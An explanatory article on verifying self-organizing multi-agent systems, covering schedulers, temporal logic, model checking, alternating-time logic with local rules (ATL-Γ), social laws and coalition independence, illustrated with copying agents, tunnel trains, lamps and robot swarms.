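# Verifying whether local agent rules produce the intended collective behaviour in self-organizing multi-agent systems

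## What does it mean for local rules to produce a collective behaviour?

A self-organizing multi-agent system is a group of agents that act without a central controller. An agent can be anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on what it senses, such as an animal, a robot or a program that trades shares. Each agent follows a local rule, which determines its next action from its own state and from what it senses or receives from some of the others. Any order in the group comes from these separate actions. Verification means proving from the rules that the group will do what its designer intended, or finding a way in which it can fail.

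Ants are the usual example from nature. Some foraging species gradually discover the shortest path between a food source and the nest, although each ant has only limited knowledge of the others (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026, *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*).

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes robots that drive forward at constant speed. Each carries a sensor that outputs 1 if another robot is anywhere in a cone ahead of it and 0 if not. The robot turns one way as sharply as it can when the output is 1, and the other way when it is 0. Under the right conditions the robots end up circling together, although nothing in the rule specifies a circle.

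The designer of such a group wants a circle but can only program the rule into each robot, since no single robot can form a circle. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a group of simple agents without a controller tolerates the loss of a few members and can grow without any change to the agents' programs. But the group's behaviour is hard to foresee from the rules. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, attribute this difficulty to the fact that developers usually build self-organizing systems from the bottom up. In conventional top-down development, engineers start from the goal and split it into modules, so that correct agents guarantee the goal. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the failures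 that result from bottom-up development to a mismatch between the true, global specification and the local approximation of it that the agents work with.

### States, computations and schedulers

A proof about a multi-agent system requires a mathematical model of it. The model is built from global states, each of which consists of the states of all agents and of the environment at one moment. A transition system is the set of possible global states, with an arrow from one to another wherever a single step can lead from the first to the second. A computation, or path, is an infinite sequence of global states that follows these arrows.

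In the framework of Luo and colleagues, all agents choose an action at every step, and the combined actions determine the next state. If every agent also follows a rule that allows exactly one action, only one computation starts from any given state. This result depends on every agent acting at every step, because if some agents may act while others wait, the rules alone don't determine what happens next.

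The missing part is the scheduler, the assumption about which agents act at each step. Research on mobile robots has catalogued schedulers in detail. Robots in these models repeat a cycle of looking at their surroundings, computing a destination and moving. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) defines several schedulers. Under a fully synchronous scheduler, every robot completes a cycle in every round, and under a semi-synchronous one, any nonempty subset may do so. A sequential scheduler lets one robot act at a time, and round-robin adds a fixed cyclic order. Under an asynchronous scheduler, the cycles overlap, so a robot may act on an observation that is out of date.

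Most of this work also assumes fairness, meaning that every agent acts infinitely often. In *A Minimum Exact Disjunctive Basis for Two-Robot Solvability Profiles*, Ninomiya, Naito and colleagues (2026) treat the scheduler as a computational resource, like memory and communication, because some tasks can be solved under one scheduler but not another.

Suppose scheduler A permits every computation that scheduler B permits, and more. Then a rule that is correct under A is also correct under B, and a task that is impossible under B is also impossible under A (Défago, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2016, *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering*). A designer who is unsure about timing therefore gains most from proving the rule correct under a permissive scheduler, if that is possible.

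Sometimes the timing is a design decision. Many electronic exchanges process orders one by one as they arrive, which lets the fastest traders profit from tiny differences in reaction time. Inverso and colleagues contrast this with batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and process them together.

### Saying what should happen over time

A global property is a precise statement about the whole system over time, such as "all agents eventually agree for good". Linear temporal logic, the most common language for such statements, starts from plain facts about a single state and adds a few operators:

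- **Next**, written X p: p holds in the next state.
- **Always**, written G p: p holds now and in every later state.
- **Eventually**, written F p: p holds now or in some later state.
- **Until**, written p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before it.

A system satisfies a formula if every computation from every initial state satisfies it.

The operators combine, and their order matters. "Always eventually p", or G F p, means that at every moment, p holds then or at some later moment, so p recurs forever but may lapse in between. "Eventually always p", or F G p, means that from some moment on, p holds without a break. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies the first but not the second. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, ask whether each robot is always eventually in contact with others. Wada, Masuzawa and Sudo (2026),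 in *Rendezvous under Variable Disorientation*, use the stronger "eventually always" form, counting two robots as having met only if, from some time on, their positions always coincide.

Properties also differ in what it takes to refute them. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, so a finite stretch of a computation in which the bad thing occurs is enough to refute it. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. No finite stretch can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later.

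*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks coordination protocols for groups of language-model agents. It checks that two agents never hold the same lock at once and that the group never reaches a deadlock, which are both safety properties. It does not check two liveness properties, whether the protocol is sure to finish and whether an agent might wait forever for its turn.

Many goals combine liveness and safety. Défago and colleagues define the gathering of robots at one point by two conditions. Convergence, a liveness property, requires the robots to reach a common location after finitely many steps. Closure, a safety property, requires robots that share a location to keep sharing one. Together, the conditions require the robots to be "eventually always gathered".

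### Two agents that copy each other

A two-agent system shows how much collective behaviour depends on the scheduler. Each agent holds a bit and follows the rule "copy the other". The goal is for the agents to eventually agree permanently. The possible global states are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In (0,0) and (1,1), the agents already agree, so copying changes nothing.

Whether a local rule produces the intended behaviour can depend on the scheduler. Suppose two agents should reach agreement, each copies the other's bit when it acts, and they start from (0,1). If both act at once, the state alternates between (1,0) and (0,1), so they never agree. If they act one at a time, they agree after the first step, at (1,1) if agent 1 goes first and (0,0) if agent 2 does.

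The copying rule still fails under a scheduler that lets any nonempty subset of agents act, because both agents may then act together at every step. Requiring fairness does not exclude this computation, since both agents act infinitely often in it. A rule fails if even one permitted computation fails. Wada and colleagues define a scheduler under which two robots either act together forever, or act together for a while and then alternate. The copying pair reaches agreement on every computation that eventually alternates, but the rule still fails because of the one computation in which the alternation never starts.

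Asynchrony brings a subtler failure. Suppose reading and writing are separate steps, so the global state must also record what each agent last read. From (0,1), both agents read before either writes. Agent 1 writes the 1 it read, making the state (1,1). Then agent 2 writes the 0 it read earlier, making the state (1,0). The same sequence of reads and writes now leads through (0,0) back to (0,1). If this cycle repeats forever, the agents keep reaching agreement but never stay in it, so the run satisfies "always eventually agree" but not "eventually always agree".

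| How the agents act, starting from (0,1) | Once agreed, always agreed (safety) | Always eventually agreed | Eventually always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at every step | holds | fails | fails |
| One at a time, in any order | holds | holds | holds |
| Any nonempty subset at each step | holds | fails | fails |
| Separate reads and writes, one write at a time, fair | fails | holds | fails |

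Défago and colleagues mention that two robots without memory may swap places endlessly if each moves to where it saw the other. If they move one at a time, the first completed move brings them together.

*An ASP-based Approach for Attractor Enumeration in Synchronous and Asynchronous Boolean Networks* (2019) includes a parallel example from gene networks, in which two genes follow a slightly different rule. When both genes update together, the network can alternate between (1,0) and (0,1) forever. When one gene updates at a time, the cycle disappears and (0,0) is the only long-run outcome. Nobody can choose the scheduler for genes, and, as Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues observe in *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (2022), there is not yet a biological argument for any particular one.

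### What a model checker does

Four states can easily be checked by hand, and a model checker does the same job automatically for systems with millions of states. It takes a finite model and a formula as input. In the work of Dixon and colleagues, the model consists of one small transition system per robot, and the model checker combines these into a single large one. It outputs "true" if every computation satisfies the formula. Otherwise it outputs "false" and a counterexample, which is a computation that violates the formula.

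An exhaustive check is possible because the system has only finitely many states, even though it may have infinitely many computations. The program can test a safety property by searching for a reachable bad state, and a liveness property by searching for a reachable loop in which the good thing never happens. For the copying pair under simultaneous action, the counterexample is the loop from (0,1) to (1,0) and back. The counterexamples that Dixon and colleagues obtained for a robot aggregation rule also contain loops. After a few opening moves, the system enters a loop in which at least one robot stays out of contact forever.

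A simulation run, by contrast, follows one computation for a limited time. Inverso and colleagues count about 34,000 orders in which the actions of only three agents can interleave when each agent takes four actions. A protocol can succeed in every observed run and still stall in an order that nobody tried. Xia and colleagues give this as their reason for using a model checker.

Suppose that a simulator of the copying pair picks at random, in each round, whether agent 1, agent 2 or both will act. The chance that the agents still disagree after ten rounds is one in 59,049, so practically every run ends in agreement. A model checker that allows the same three choices still returns "false", because it determines whether the rule can fail at all, while the simulation estimates how often it fails under random timing. Which answer matters depends on the real system. If the two agents are identical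 devices on a shared clock, they always act together, and the simulator's random timing does not represent them.

An exhaustive check covers every computation of the model, but the model may leave out something important about the real system. The check is also limited by state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of global states as the number of agents increases.

### What a verdict depends on

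Every verdict depends on the rules, the model of timing and environment, and the formula. The copying pair showed the effect of timing and of the formula. The rules matter too. If agent 2 keeps its bit instead of copying, agent 1 eventually copies a bit that never changes, and the pair then agrees for good under every fair scheduler in the table. Even this rule fails without fairness, because agent 1 might never act. Simultaneous action is sometimes the easier case. The aggregation rule that Dixon and colleagues tested kept two robots in contact only when both moved at once.

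Writing the formula is error-prone, although it looks like the easiest part. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic and found that translating English sentences into formulas was the most common source of errors. A model checker can't detect a mistranslation, because it checks whatever formula it receives.

One possible aim for a flock of birds is that "the group stays together". Reynolds's model from the late 1980s produces flock-like movement from three local rules: move closer to distant flockmates, adapt to the movements of neighbours, and keep a minimum distance. In *Modelling Flocks of Birds from the Bottom Up*, De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues built their own flock model and simulated an attack by a bird of prey. The flock split into smaller groups and regathered once the threat had passed.

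Whether a flock stays together when a predator splits it depends on how "together" is defined, even if the birds follow the same rules throughout. "Always together" is false once the flock splits. "Always eventually together" is true if the flock regathers after every attack, however many there are. "Eventually always together" also requires the splitting to stop at some point, so it is false if a predator keeps returning and scattering the flock.

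"Together" also needs a definition. Vega and Nowzari insist on measurable quantities, and for aggregation they compare the total area of the robots' bodies with the area of the convex region that the group spans. Dixon and colleagues require that each robot always eventually has at least one other robot within range. This works well enough for the two or three robots they checked, but they note that four robots can split into two pairs that drift apart forever and still meet this requirement, because each robot stays in range of its partner.

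## How can a logic say that agents reach a goal by following their rules?

A formula of linear temporal logic describes what happens in a system, but not which agents bring it about. A designer who has written a rule for each agent needs to state that certain agents guarantee an outcome by following their rules. The logics that can express this grew out of game theory and an older, simpler idea, the social law.

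### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. If the programmers agreed on nothing, the robots would constantly get in each other's way. A central controller could settle the conflicts, or the robots could negotiate, but both methods may fail when conflicts are frequent. A social law is a set of restrictions that all the programmers accept in advance. For example, a law that every robot must keep to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation, provided every robot follows it.

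Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on an n × n grid. Under the strictest law, every robot moves constantly along the same winding loop through every position. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to travel around the whole grid, about n² steps, to reach an adjacent position. A more flexible law requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. It sets up one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a fixed pattern of movement inside the blocks between the lanes. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a robot that would need t time units on its own can reach its goal in roughly t + 2n.

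In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general definition, a social law is a list of actions, each with a condition under which the law forbids it. The designer also chooses "focal" states that agents may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan guaranteed to reach any other focal state, as long as the other agents also obey the law. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, although checking a proposed law is easy.

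The winding loop allows each robot exactly one action in each position, so it is already a local rule. Most social laws only forbid some actions and let the agents choose among the rest.

### Joint actions

To state what a rule achieves, a model has to record which actions cause which transitions. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, use a model called a concurrent game structure, which Luo and colleagues adopt. It consists of:

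- a fixed number of agents
- a finite set of states, with a list of the facts that are true in each
- for each agent in each state, at least one available action
- a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and each joint action, where a joint action is a choice of one action by every agent.

Luo and colleagues illustrate their framework with an example from earlier work by Wooldridge and van der Hoek. Two trains approach opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. Each train can go or wait.

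| Train 1 | Train 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | train 1 is through, train 2 is still waiting |
| wait | go | train 2 is through, train 1 is still waiting |
| go | go | crash |
| wait | wait | no change |

Once one train is through, the other can follow safely. The goal is a state in which both trains have passed, written "passed" in the formulas below.

### What a group is able to achieve

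Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what agents are able to achieve. A strategy for an agent is a function that picks one of its available actions after every possible history of the system. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of coalition A have strategies that make ψ true on every computation that can result, whatever the other agents do. Alur and colleagues explain this as a game in which, at each step, one player chooses actions for everyone in A, and then an opponent chooses actions for everyone else. The formula is true if the first player can always make ψ true.

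For the trains, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F passed is true, since train 1 can go while train 2 waits, and then train 2 can go. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F passed is false, because train 2 may go whenever train 1 goes, causing a crash, and may wait for as long as train 1 waits.

Two extreme cases connect ATL with ordinary model checking. If A is empty, the opponent chooses everything, so ψ must hold on all computations. If A contains every agent, the opponent has no choices, and the formula is true if at least one computation satisfies ψ. The second case guarantees little about a self-organizing system, because its agents may never choose the actions that produce that computation.

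### From consulting others to acting

The framework of Luo and colleagues adds the agents' rules to the concurrent game structure. Each agent has an internal function that determines what information it gives out in each state. A train gives out its urgency, while a robot in a sensor network might give out the area it covers.

The local rule of an agent a is a pair (τ, γ). The function τ gives, for each state, the set of agents that a must consult, which may include a itself. The function γ turns their answers into a single action, which must be available to a in that state.

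At the tunnel entrance, each train compares its urgency with the other's. Train 1 goes if it is at least as urgent as train 2, and otherwise waits. Train 2 goes only if it is strictly more urgent than train 1. Once one train is through, the other considers only its own urgency and goes.

These rules are local only in a weak sense, because Luo and colleagues count the current state as part of an agent's local view, so τ may depend on the whole global state. For example, a rule could have train 1 consult train 2 only if a rock has fallen at the far end of the tunnel, even though train 1 cannot know about the rock. If real agents are to follow the rules, the modeller must ensure that each agent's rule gives the same result in all states that the agent cannot tell apart.

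### The computations that remain

Suppose the members of coalition A follow their rules and all other agents act freely. Luo and colleagues write out(q, Γ_A) for the set of computations that can then occur from a state q, where Γ_A stands for the rules of A's members. A computation belongs to this set if, at every step, some joint action leads to the next state and includes the action that each member's rule prescribes. The same joint action must do this for all members at once, which will matter for checking.

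The logic ATL-Γ has a formula ⟨A⟩ψ, with single brackets, which is true in q if ψ holds on every computation in out(q, Γ_A). Informally, the members of A bring about ψ by following their rules, whatever the others do. Shoham and Tennenholtz had assumed that every agent obeys and left open what happens if some do not, whereas ATL-Γ lets the designer choose which agents are assumed to obey.

Adding agents to a coalition A can only remove computations, so any coalition that contains A also guarantees every outcome that A guarantees. When all agents follow their rules, only one computation remains.

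Each coalition operator in ATL-Γ takes exactly one temporal operator, so "eventually always agree" has no direct translation. The nearest formula is ⟨A⟩F⟨A⟩G agree, which requires the system to reach a state from which A guarantees permanent agreement. If A contains all agents, this is equivalent to "eventually always agree", because there is only one computation.

For a smaller coalition, the nested formula is stricter. Suppose an outsider can disrupt the agreement once, for one step, whenever it chooses. Agreement then eventually becomes permanent on every computation. But if the outsider never uses its chance, the coalition never reaches a state in which it can rule out a disruption, so the nested formula is false.

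### The tunnel with and without a tie-break

An internal function has a fixed output in each state, so a check of the trains' rules must treat different urgencies as different starting states. The outcome depends only on how the two urgencies compare, so there are three cases: train 1 is more urgent, train 2 is more urgent, or they are equally urgent. Luo and colleagues also consider a variant without the tie-break in train 1's favour, where each train goes only if it is strictly more urgent than the other.

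| Urgency | With tie-break: trains 1 and 2 | Outcome | Without tie-break: trains 1 and 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train 1 more urgent | go, wait | both pass | go, wait | both pass |
| Equal | go, wait | both pass | wait, wait | deadlock |
| Train 2 more urgent | wait, go | both pass | wait, go | both pass |

With the tie-break, exactly one train goes at the first step in every case and the other follows, so the formula ⟨1,2⟩F passed is true. Without the tie-break, two equally urgent trains both wait. Nothing has changed at the next step, so they receive the same answers and wait again, and so on forever. The formula ⟨1,2⟩F passed is then false, but the ATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F passed is still true, because the trains could pass safely if one of them broke its rule.

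If a coalition's rules guarantee an outcome, the coalition has a strategy for achieving it, because following the rules is a strategy. So if ATL model checking shows that the coalition has no such strategy, no set of rules for that coalition can guarantee the outcome. If the coalition does have one, the rules the designer wrote may still fail to guarantee the outcome.

The tie-break works because it gives the trains different rules. If both trains applied the same rule to their own and the other's urgency, they would always take the same action when the urgencies were equal, and would either crash or wait forever.

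A single train cannot guarantee that both pass, but it can sometimes guarantee that they don't crash. When train 2 is more urgent, train 1 waits at the entrance, so nothing train 2 does can cause a crash. The formula ⟨1⟩G ¬crash, where ¬ means "not", is then true. When train 1 is more urgent, the formula is false, because train 1 goes and train 2 might go as well. Luo and colleagues build on such comparisons to define a coalition's full contribution to an outcome, which also depends on whom its members consult.

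The positive result for the tie-break rule covers all urgencies, but it assumes that both trains compare the same two values. Suppose train 1 has urgency 3, and the urgency of train 2 rises from 2 to 4 just after train 2 reports it. Train 1 compares 3 with 2 and goes, train 2 compares 4 with 3 and goes, and they crash. This cannot happen in the model because all agents receive current information immediately. A model that allows delays would have to include the messages in the global state, just as the copying pair needed a record of what each agent had last read.

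### Effectiveness, feasibility and synthesis

*Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) combined social laws with ATL and distinguished three problems. The effectiveness problem is to decide whether a given law achieves its objective, the feasibility problem is to decide whether any effective law exists, and the synthesis problem is to compute one. Checking an ATL-Γ formula solves the effectiveness problem for laws that leave each agent in the coalition only one permitted action at each step.

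The tunnel example is small enough to solve all three problems by counting. A train's rule determines whether it goes or waits at the entrance when it is more urgent, equally urgent or less urgent than the other train. With two choices in each of these three cases, there are 2³ = 8 possible rules for each train and 8² = 64 pairs of rules. A pair is effective if exactly one train goes in each case. Two of the four joint actions meet this condition in each case, so 2³ = 8 of the 64 pairs are effective.

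One of these eight pairs always sends train 1 first, regardless of urgency. It satisfies the formula because the formula requires only that both trains pass. If the designer also requires the more urgent train to go first, two pairs remain, and they differ only in which train goes first when both are equally urgent.

Trying every combination of rules soon becomes impossible. If ten agents each have to choose between two actions in each of ten situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. Algorithms can avoid trying them all in many cases, but Shoham and Tennenholtz's NP-completeness result suggests that no algorithm will always be fast.

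A model checker can decide quickly whether a coalition has a strategy in ATL, but this does not settle feasibility for a self-organizing system, because the strategy may use the complete history of global states, which no agent in such a system knows. Alur and colleagues also studied agents with only partial information about the global state, and showed that ATL model checking is then undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Checking existing rules is much easier than finding out whether suitable local rules exist.

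Designers often want to repair an existing system rather than design a new one. For social laws that people have to accept, *Conservative Social Laws*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, recommends the smallest change to existing behaviour that achieves the objective. The tie-break is a repair of this sort, because it changes what train 1 does in one situation and leaves train 2's rule unchanged.

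A designer may also be able to change the environment. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) extends ATL with operators that change the model while a formula is being evaluated. They can change whether a fact holds in a particular state, redirect a single transition or add a new state. In the tunnel, one could redirect the joint action "go, go" from the crash to the state where train 1 is through and train 2 is waiting, as if an automatic brake had stopped train 2. In the modified model, train 1 can guarantee its own passage without cooperation. Model checking for this logic still takes polynomial time in the size of the model.

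### Checking the rules with labels

To check whether a coalition's rules guarantee an outcome, Luo and colleagues translate the question into one about strategies. Their procedure, which they adapt from the work on ATL, has three steps:

1. Expand each state into pairs that record the previous state as well as the current one. A separate version of each state, with no predecessor, represents the start of a computation.
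2. Attach the label "followed" for agent a to a pair if some joint action that includes a's prescribed action leads from the previous state to the current one.
3. Check whether coalition A has a strategy under which all its members' "followed" labels are always present and ψ is true.

The formula in the last step belongs to ATL*, an extension of ATL that allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators after a coalition. Model checking for ATL* takes doubly exponential time in general. Luo and colleagues avoid this by removing moves that break the "followed" condition and solving an ordinary ATL game on what is left. They state that this takes O(m²·n·l) time for a system with m states, a coalition of n agents and a formula of length l. The square comes from the pairs of states, and m is subject to state explosion.

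The labels work as intended in the tunnel example. The four joint actions at the entrance lead to four different states, so the next state shows what each train did.

Taken literally, the formula in the last step of the definition is false in every starting state, because "always" includes the present moment and states at the start of a computation have no "followed" labels. Requiring the labels only from the second state onwards fixes this small error. A more serious problem arises when different joint actions lead to the same state.

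### When the labels give the wrong answer

The following counterexample is not from the published literature, but it is small enough to check by hand. Two agents stand at opposite ends of a corridor, each next to a switch for the same lamp. Flipping one switch toggles the lamp, and flipping both at once leaves it unchanged. The state records only whether the lamp is on. Each agent's rule is to flip its switch at every step, and the lamp is initially off.

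| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Lamp after one step | Who follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip | flip | off | both |
| flip | stay | on | agent 1 only |
| stay | flip | on | agent 2 only |
| stay | stay | off | neither |

If both agents follow their rules, the lamp stays off forever, so ⟨1,2⟩F on is false, but evaluating it with the labels gives true. The step from off to on gets agent 1's label because "flip, stay" produces that step and agent 1 flips. It also gets agent 2's label because "stay, flip" produces the same step and agent 2 flips. The step therefore has both labels, although no single joint action turns the lamp on while both agents follow their rules.

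All other steps between the two states also receive both labels, so the labels exclude nothing. The coalition can then satisfy the translated formula with a strategy in which agent 1 flips and agent 2 stays, so the procedure reports that the rules succeed even though they fail.

Even a coalition of one agent can cause this error. Suppose agent 1 can open a door with a key or push it, but pushing works only if agent 2 pushes at the same moment. Once open, the door stays open. Agent 1's rule is to push, which does not guarantee that the door opens, since agent 2 may never push. But the step from closed to open carries the label for agent 1, because pushing can lead to it. A strategy of using the key therefore satisfies the translated formula, although it breaks the rule.

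For a single coalition formula, once the slip about starting states is corrected, the procedure can approve rules that fail but can't reject rules that work. This is because if the rules guarantee ψ, following them is a strategy that satisfies the translated formula. For a safety check, approving rules that fail is the worse kind of error.

The definition of ATL-Γ is sound, because it requires one joint action in which all members of the coalition obey their rules. The error comes from the labels, which describe pairs of states and so omit the actions between them.

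### A direct check

A simpler procedure avoids the problem by deleting from the transition function every joint action in which a member of A departs from its rule, then checking whether ψ holds on all the remaining computations. These are, by definition, exactly the computations in out(q, Γ_A), so the answer is correct. Every state keeps at least one joint action, because each rule prescribes an available action and every other agent has at least one available.

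In the lamp example, only "flip, flip" survives in each state. The one remaining computation from the start stays in the off state forever, and the check returns "false". For the door, both "push, push" and "push, rest" survive, and the second allows a computation in which the door never opens.

If one coalition formula contains another, the checker starts with the innermost and marks the states where it is true. It then returns to the original model before deleting joint actions for the next coalition, because the two formulas may concern different coalitions.

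The direct check does not need strategies or pairs of states, so an ordinary model checker for statements about all computations can perform it. If the transition function is a table with T entries, one for each joint action in each state, the check runs in O(T·n·l) time, counting the lookup of a rule's action as one step. This is within Luo and colleagues' bound as long as T is at most m².

But Alur and colleagues point out that the number of transitions in a concurrent game structure, T, is not limited by the square of the number of states, m², and it can be much larger. For example, a lamp with 20 switches and one agent at each has only two states, so m² is 4, but its transition table has 2 × 2²⁰ entries, or about two million. A bound in terms of m, n and l alone therefore leaves out the time it takes to read the table.

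*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) examines the same problem for ATL. Model checking takes polynomial time if the input lists every transition, but the list can be exponentially long in the number of agents. Describing the transitions with logical formulas shortens the input, but the problem then becomes harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

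A designer who only wants to know whether the whole system works doesn't need most of the table. When all agents follow their rules, each state has a single permitted joint action, which the checker can compute from the rules. For the lamp with 20 switches, the checker looks up only two entries. If only ten of the 20 agents belong to the coalition, the other ten can combine their actions in 1,024 ways in each state, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

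## Which agents does the outcome depend on?

When all the agents together achieve their goal, a model checker returns only "true". The designer still doesn't know which agents success depends on, which ones can change without harm, or whose rule to rewrite if the goal changes. Luo and colleagues write that a positive answer for the whole system "does not explain anything". They therefore also check smaller coalitions and examine where each coalition's members get their information.

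### What outsiders do and what they report

In the tunnel example, train 1 alone guarantees that there is no crash if train 2 is more urgent. Train 1 waits only if train 2 reports a higher urgency, so the guarantee depends on that report but holds whatever else train 2 does.

Luo and colleagues separate these two forms of dependence with two definitions:

- A coalition A is semantically independent with respect to a formula ψ, from a state q, if the ATL-Γ formula ⟨A⟩ψ is true in q, so that its members guarantee ψ by following their rules.
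- A is structurally independent from q if its members consult only one another in every state that can arise from q while they follow their rules and the other agents act freely.

A coalition is an "independent component" in a particular state if its members take information only from one another in that state. They may still give information to outsiders.

Train 1 is semantically independent with respect to "no crash" but not structurally independent, because it takes input from train 2. Luo and colleagues describe the reverse case with two agents that don't communicate. Each has the rule "play action α", and the pair reaches its goal only if both play α. Agent 1 by itself is structurally independent, because it takes no input from agent 2, but it is not semantically independent with respect to the goal, because agent 2 may play something else.

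A coalition has full contribution to ψ if it is both semantically and structurally independent and no smaller coalition inside it is both. Without the last condition, the definition would be of little use, because the set of all agents would qualify whenever the rules work. That set has no outsiders to consult, so it is always structurally independent. In the 2025 journal version of the framework, Luo and colleagues call a coalition with full contribution "fully independent".

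Under the tie-break rule, the two trains together have full contribution to both passing. Neither train alone can guarantee that both pass, and each consults the other at the entrance.

### A third train

Structural independence is a strict condition because it covers states that arise only if outsiders break their rules. *Reasoning about the Dynamics of Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) illustrates this by adding a third train to the tunnel example. Train 2 leaves the network directly after the tunnel, but train 1 must continue to another exit that it shares with train 3. Wherever two trains compete for space, the more urgent one goes first.

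Suppose train 2 is more urgent than train 1. If all three trains follow their rules, train 3 never meets another train, because it leaves while train 1 is still waiting. But train 3 on its own is not structurally independent, because train 1 might break its rule and go while train 2 waits. Trains 1 and 3 would then have to compare urgencies at the shared exit.

Now suppose train 1 is more urgent than train 2. Trains 1 and 2 together still guarantee that train 2 gets out, whatever train 3 does. But they are no longer structurally independent, because train 1 consults train 3 at the shared exit. So by the definition, only the coalition of all three trains has full contribution to train 2's departure, even though train 2 never uses that exit.

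The definition of structural independence doesn't refer to the goal, so it counts every consultation, including those that don't affect whether the goal is reached. A coalition with full contribution may therefore contain agents that aren't needed to reach the goal. For a designer who wants to know what can change safely, this makes the definition cautious, since it may rule out some safe changes.

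### Five agents and one task

A system of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. To avoid testing them all, Luo and colleagues draw a dependence graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another if the second takes input from the first. They start with the single computation in which every agent follows its rule. A coalition that takes input from agents outside it in this computation cannot be structurally independent, so they can discard it at once.

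In one example, five agents, a to e, share a complicated task. Each agent has abilities that the others don't know about. It does the part it can, then passes the rest by wireless to agents that can continue. In the resulting graph, b takes input from a and e, d takes input from e, and c takes input from b and d.

An agent that takes no input is in layer 0 of the graph, and any other agent is one layer above the highest agent it takes input from. This puts a and e in layer 0, b and d in layer 1, and c in layer 2. Agents in the same layer never take input from each other. If agents take input from each other in a cycle, as the two trains do at the entrance, this definition gives them no layer. Luo and colleagues note that standard graph theory can shrink each cycle to a single node before assigning layers.

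A coalition is closed in the graph if no arrow enters it from outside. The layers make closed coalitions easy to list, because an agent can join only if everyone it takes input from is already in:

| Highest layer used | Closed coalitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | {a}, {e}, {a,e} |
| 1 | {d,e}, {a,d,e}, {a,b,e}, {a,b,d,e} |
| 2 | {a,b,c,d,e} |

Only eight of the 31 non-empty coalitions are closed. The coalition {b,c,d} contains both agents that c takes input from, but it is not closed because b and d need input from a and e, which are outside the coalition.

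The search then goes through the closed coalitions from smallest to largest and checks three things about each:

1. Is the coalition still closed when outsiders break their rules? If so, it is structurally independent.
2. Does it guarantee ψ?
3. Does any smaller structurally independent coalition inside it already guarantee ψ? If none does, the coalition has full contribution to ψ.

Implementations of the search should follow this description rather than the published pseudocode. Taken literally, the pseudocode records a coalition as soon as one smaller coalition fails to guarantee ψ, but the definition requires every smaller coalition to fail.

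Luo and colleagues illustrate the output with a hypothetical example of five agents, a to e. The sets {a}, {d,e} and {a,b,e} each have full contribution to a different part of the task, and all five agents together have full contribution to the whole. A designer could then see that replacing c puts the whole task at risk but none of those three parts. Replacing e could affect everything except the part that a does alone.

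How much work the graph saves depends on who consults whom. If 20 agents form a chain in which each agent after the first consults the one before it, only 20 non-empty coalitions are closed. If none of the agents consults another, all of the roughly one million coalitions are closed, so the graph rules none out.

### Which agents can change safely

A designer may not know which agents will take part in an open system, such as a road network or an online service. Luo and colleagues model a change of participants by replacing the agents' internal functions, which determine what they report, while keeping the rules and available actions the same. They prove that if no member of a coalition changes its internal function, the coalition has full contribution to ψ after the change if and only if it had full contribution before. This holds because members of a structurally independent coalition never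 use outsiders' reports, so they receive the same information and take the same actions as before.

The designer can also rewrite the outsiders' rules, because a coalition's guarantee holds whatever the outsiders do. But the result doesn't cover extra agents or new actions, because either would change the concurrent game structure. For example, if train 2 becomes able to reverse into a waiting train, the designer has to check again whether train 1 can prevent a crash by waiting.

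Luo and colleagues apply the framework to an online service that brings together users with common interests. Each user has a program called a user agent, which registers with one of several middle agents. If a user asks about someone registered with a different middle agent, that agent transfers the person to the middle agent of the user who asked.

In the example, users 1 and 2 are interested in each other, and so are users 3 and 4. At the start, middle agent 1 has users 1 and 4, middle agent 2 has user 2, and middle agent 3 has user 3. User 1 asks about user 2, who moves to middle agent 1. User 3 then asks about user 4, who moves to middle agent 3. Each pair now forms a community because its two users share a middle agent.

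Luo and colleagues conclude that users 1 and 2 and middle agents 1 and 2 have full contribution to the first community. They infer that this community will not change even if users 3 and 4 change their interests or middle agent 3 fails to register user 4. The second community depends on more agents because middle agent 3 needs information from middle agent 1.

The part about interests is wrong, because user 3 could become interested in user 2 after the first community has formed. If user 3 then asks about user 2, the same rule requires middle agent 1 to hand user 2 over to middle agent 3, which breaks up the community.

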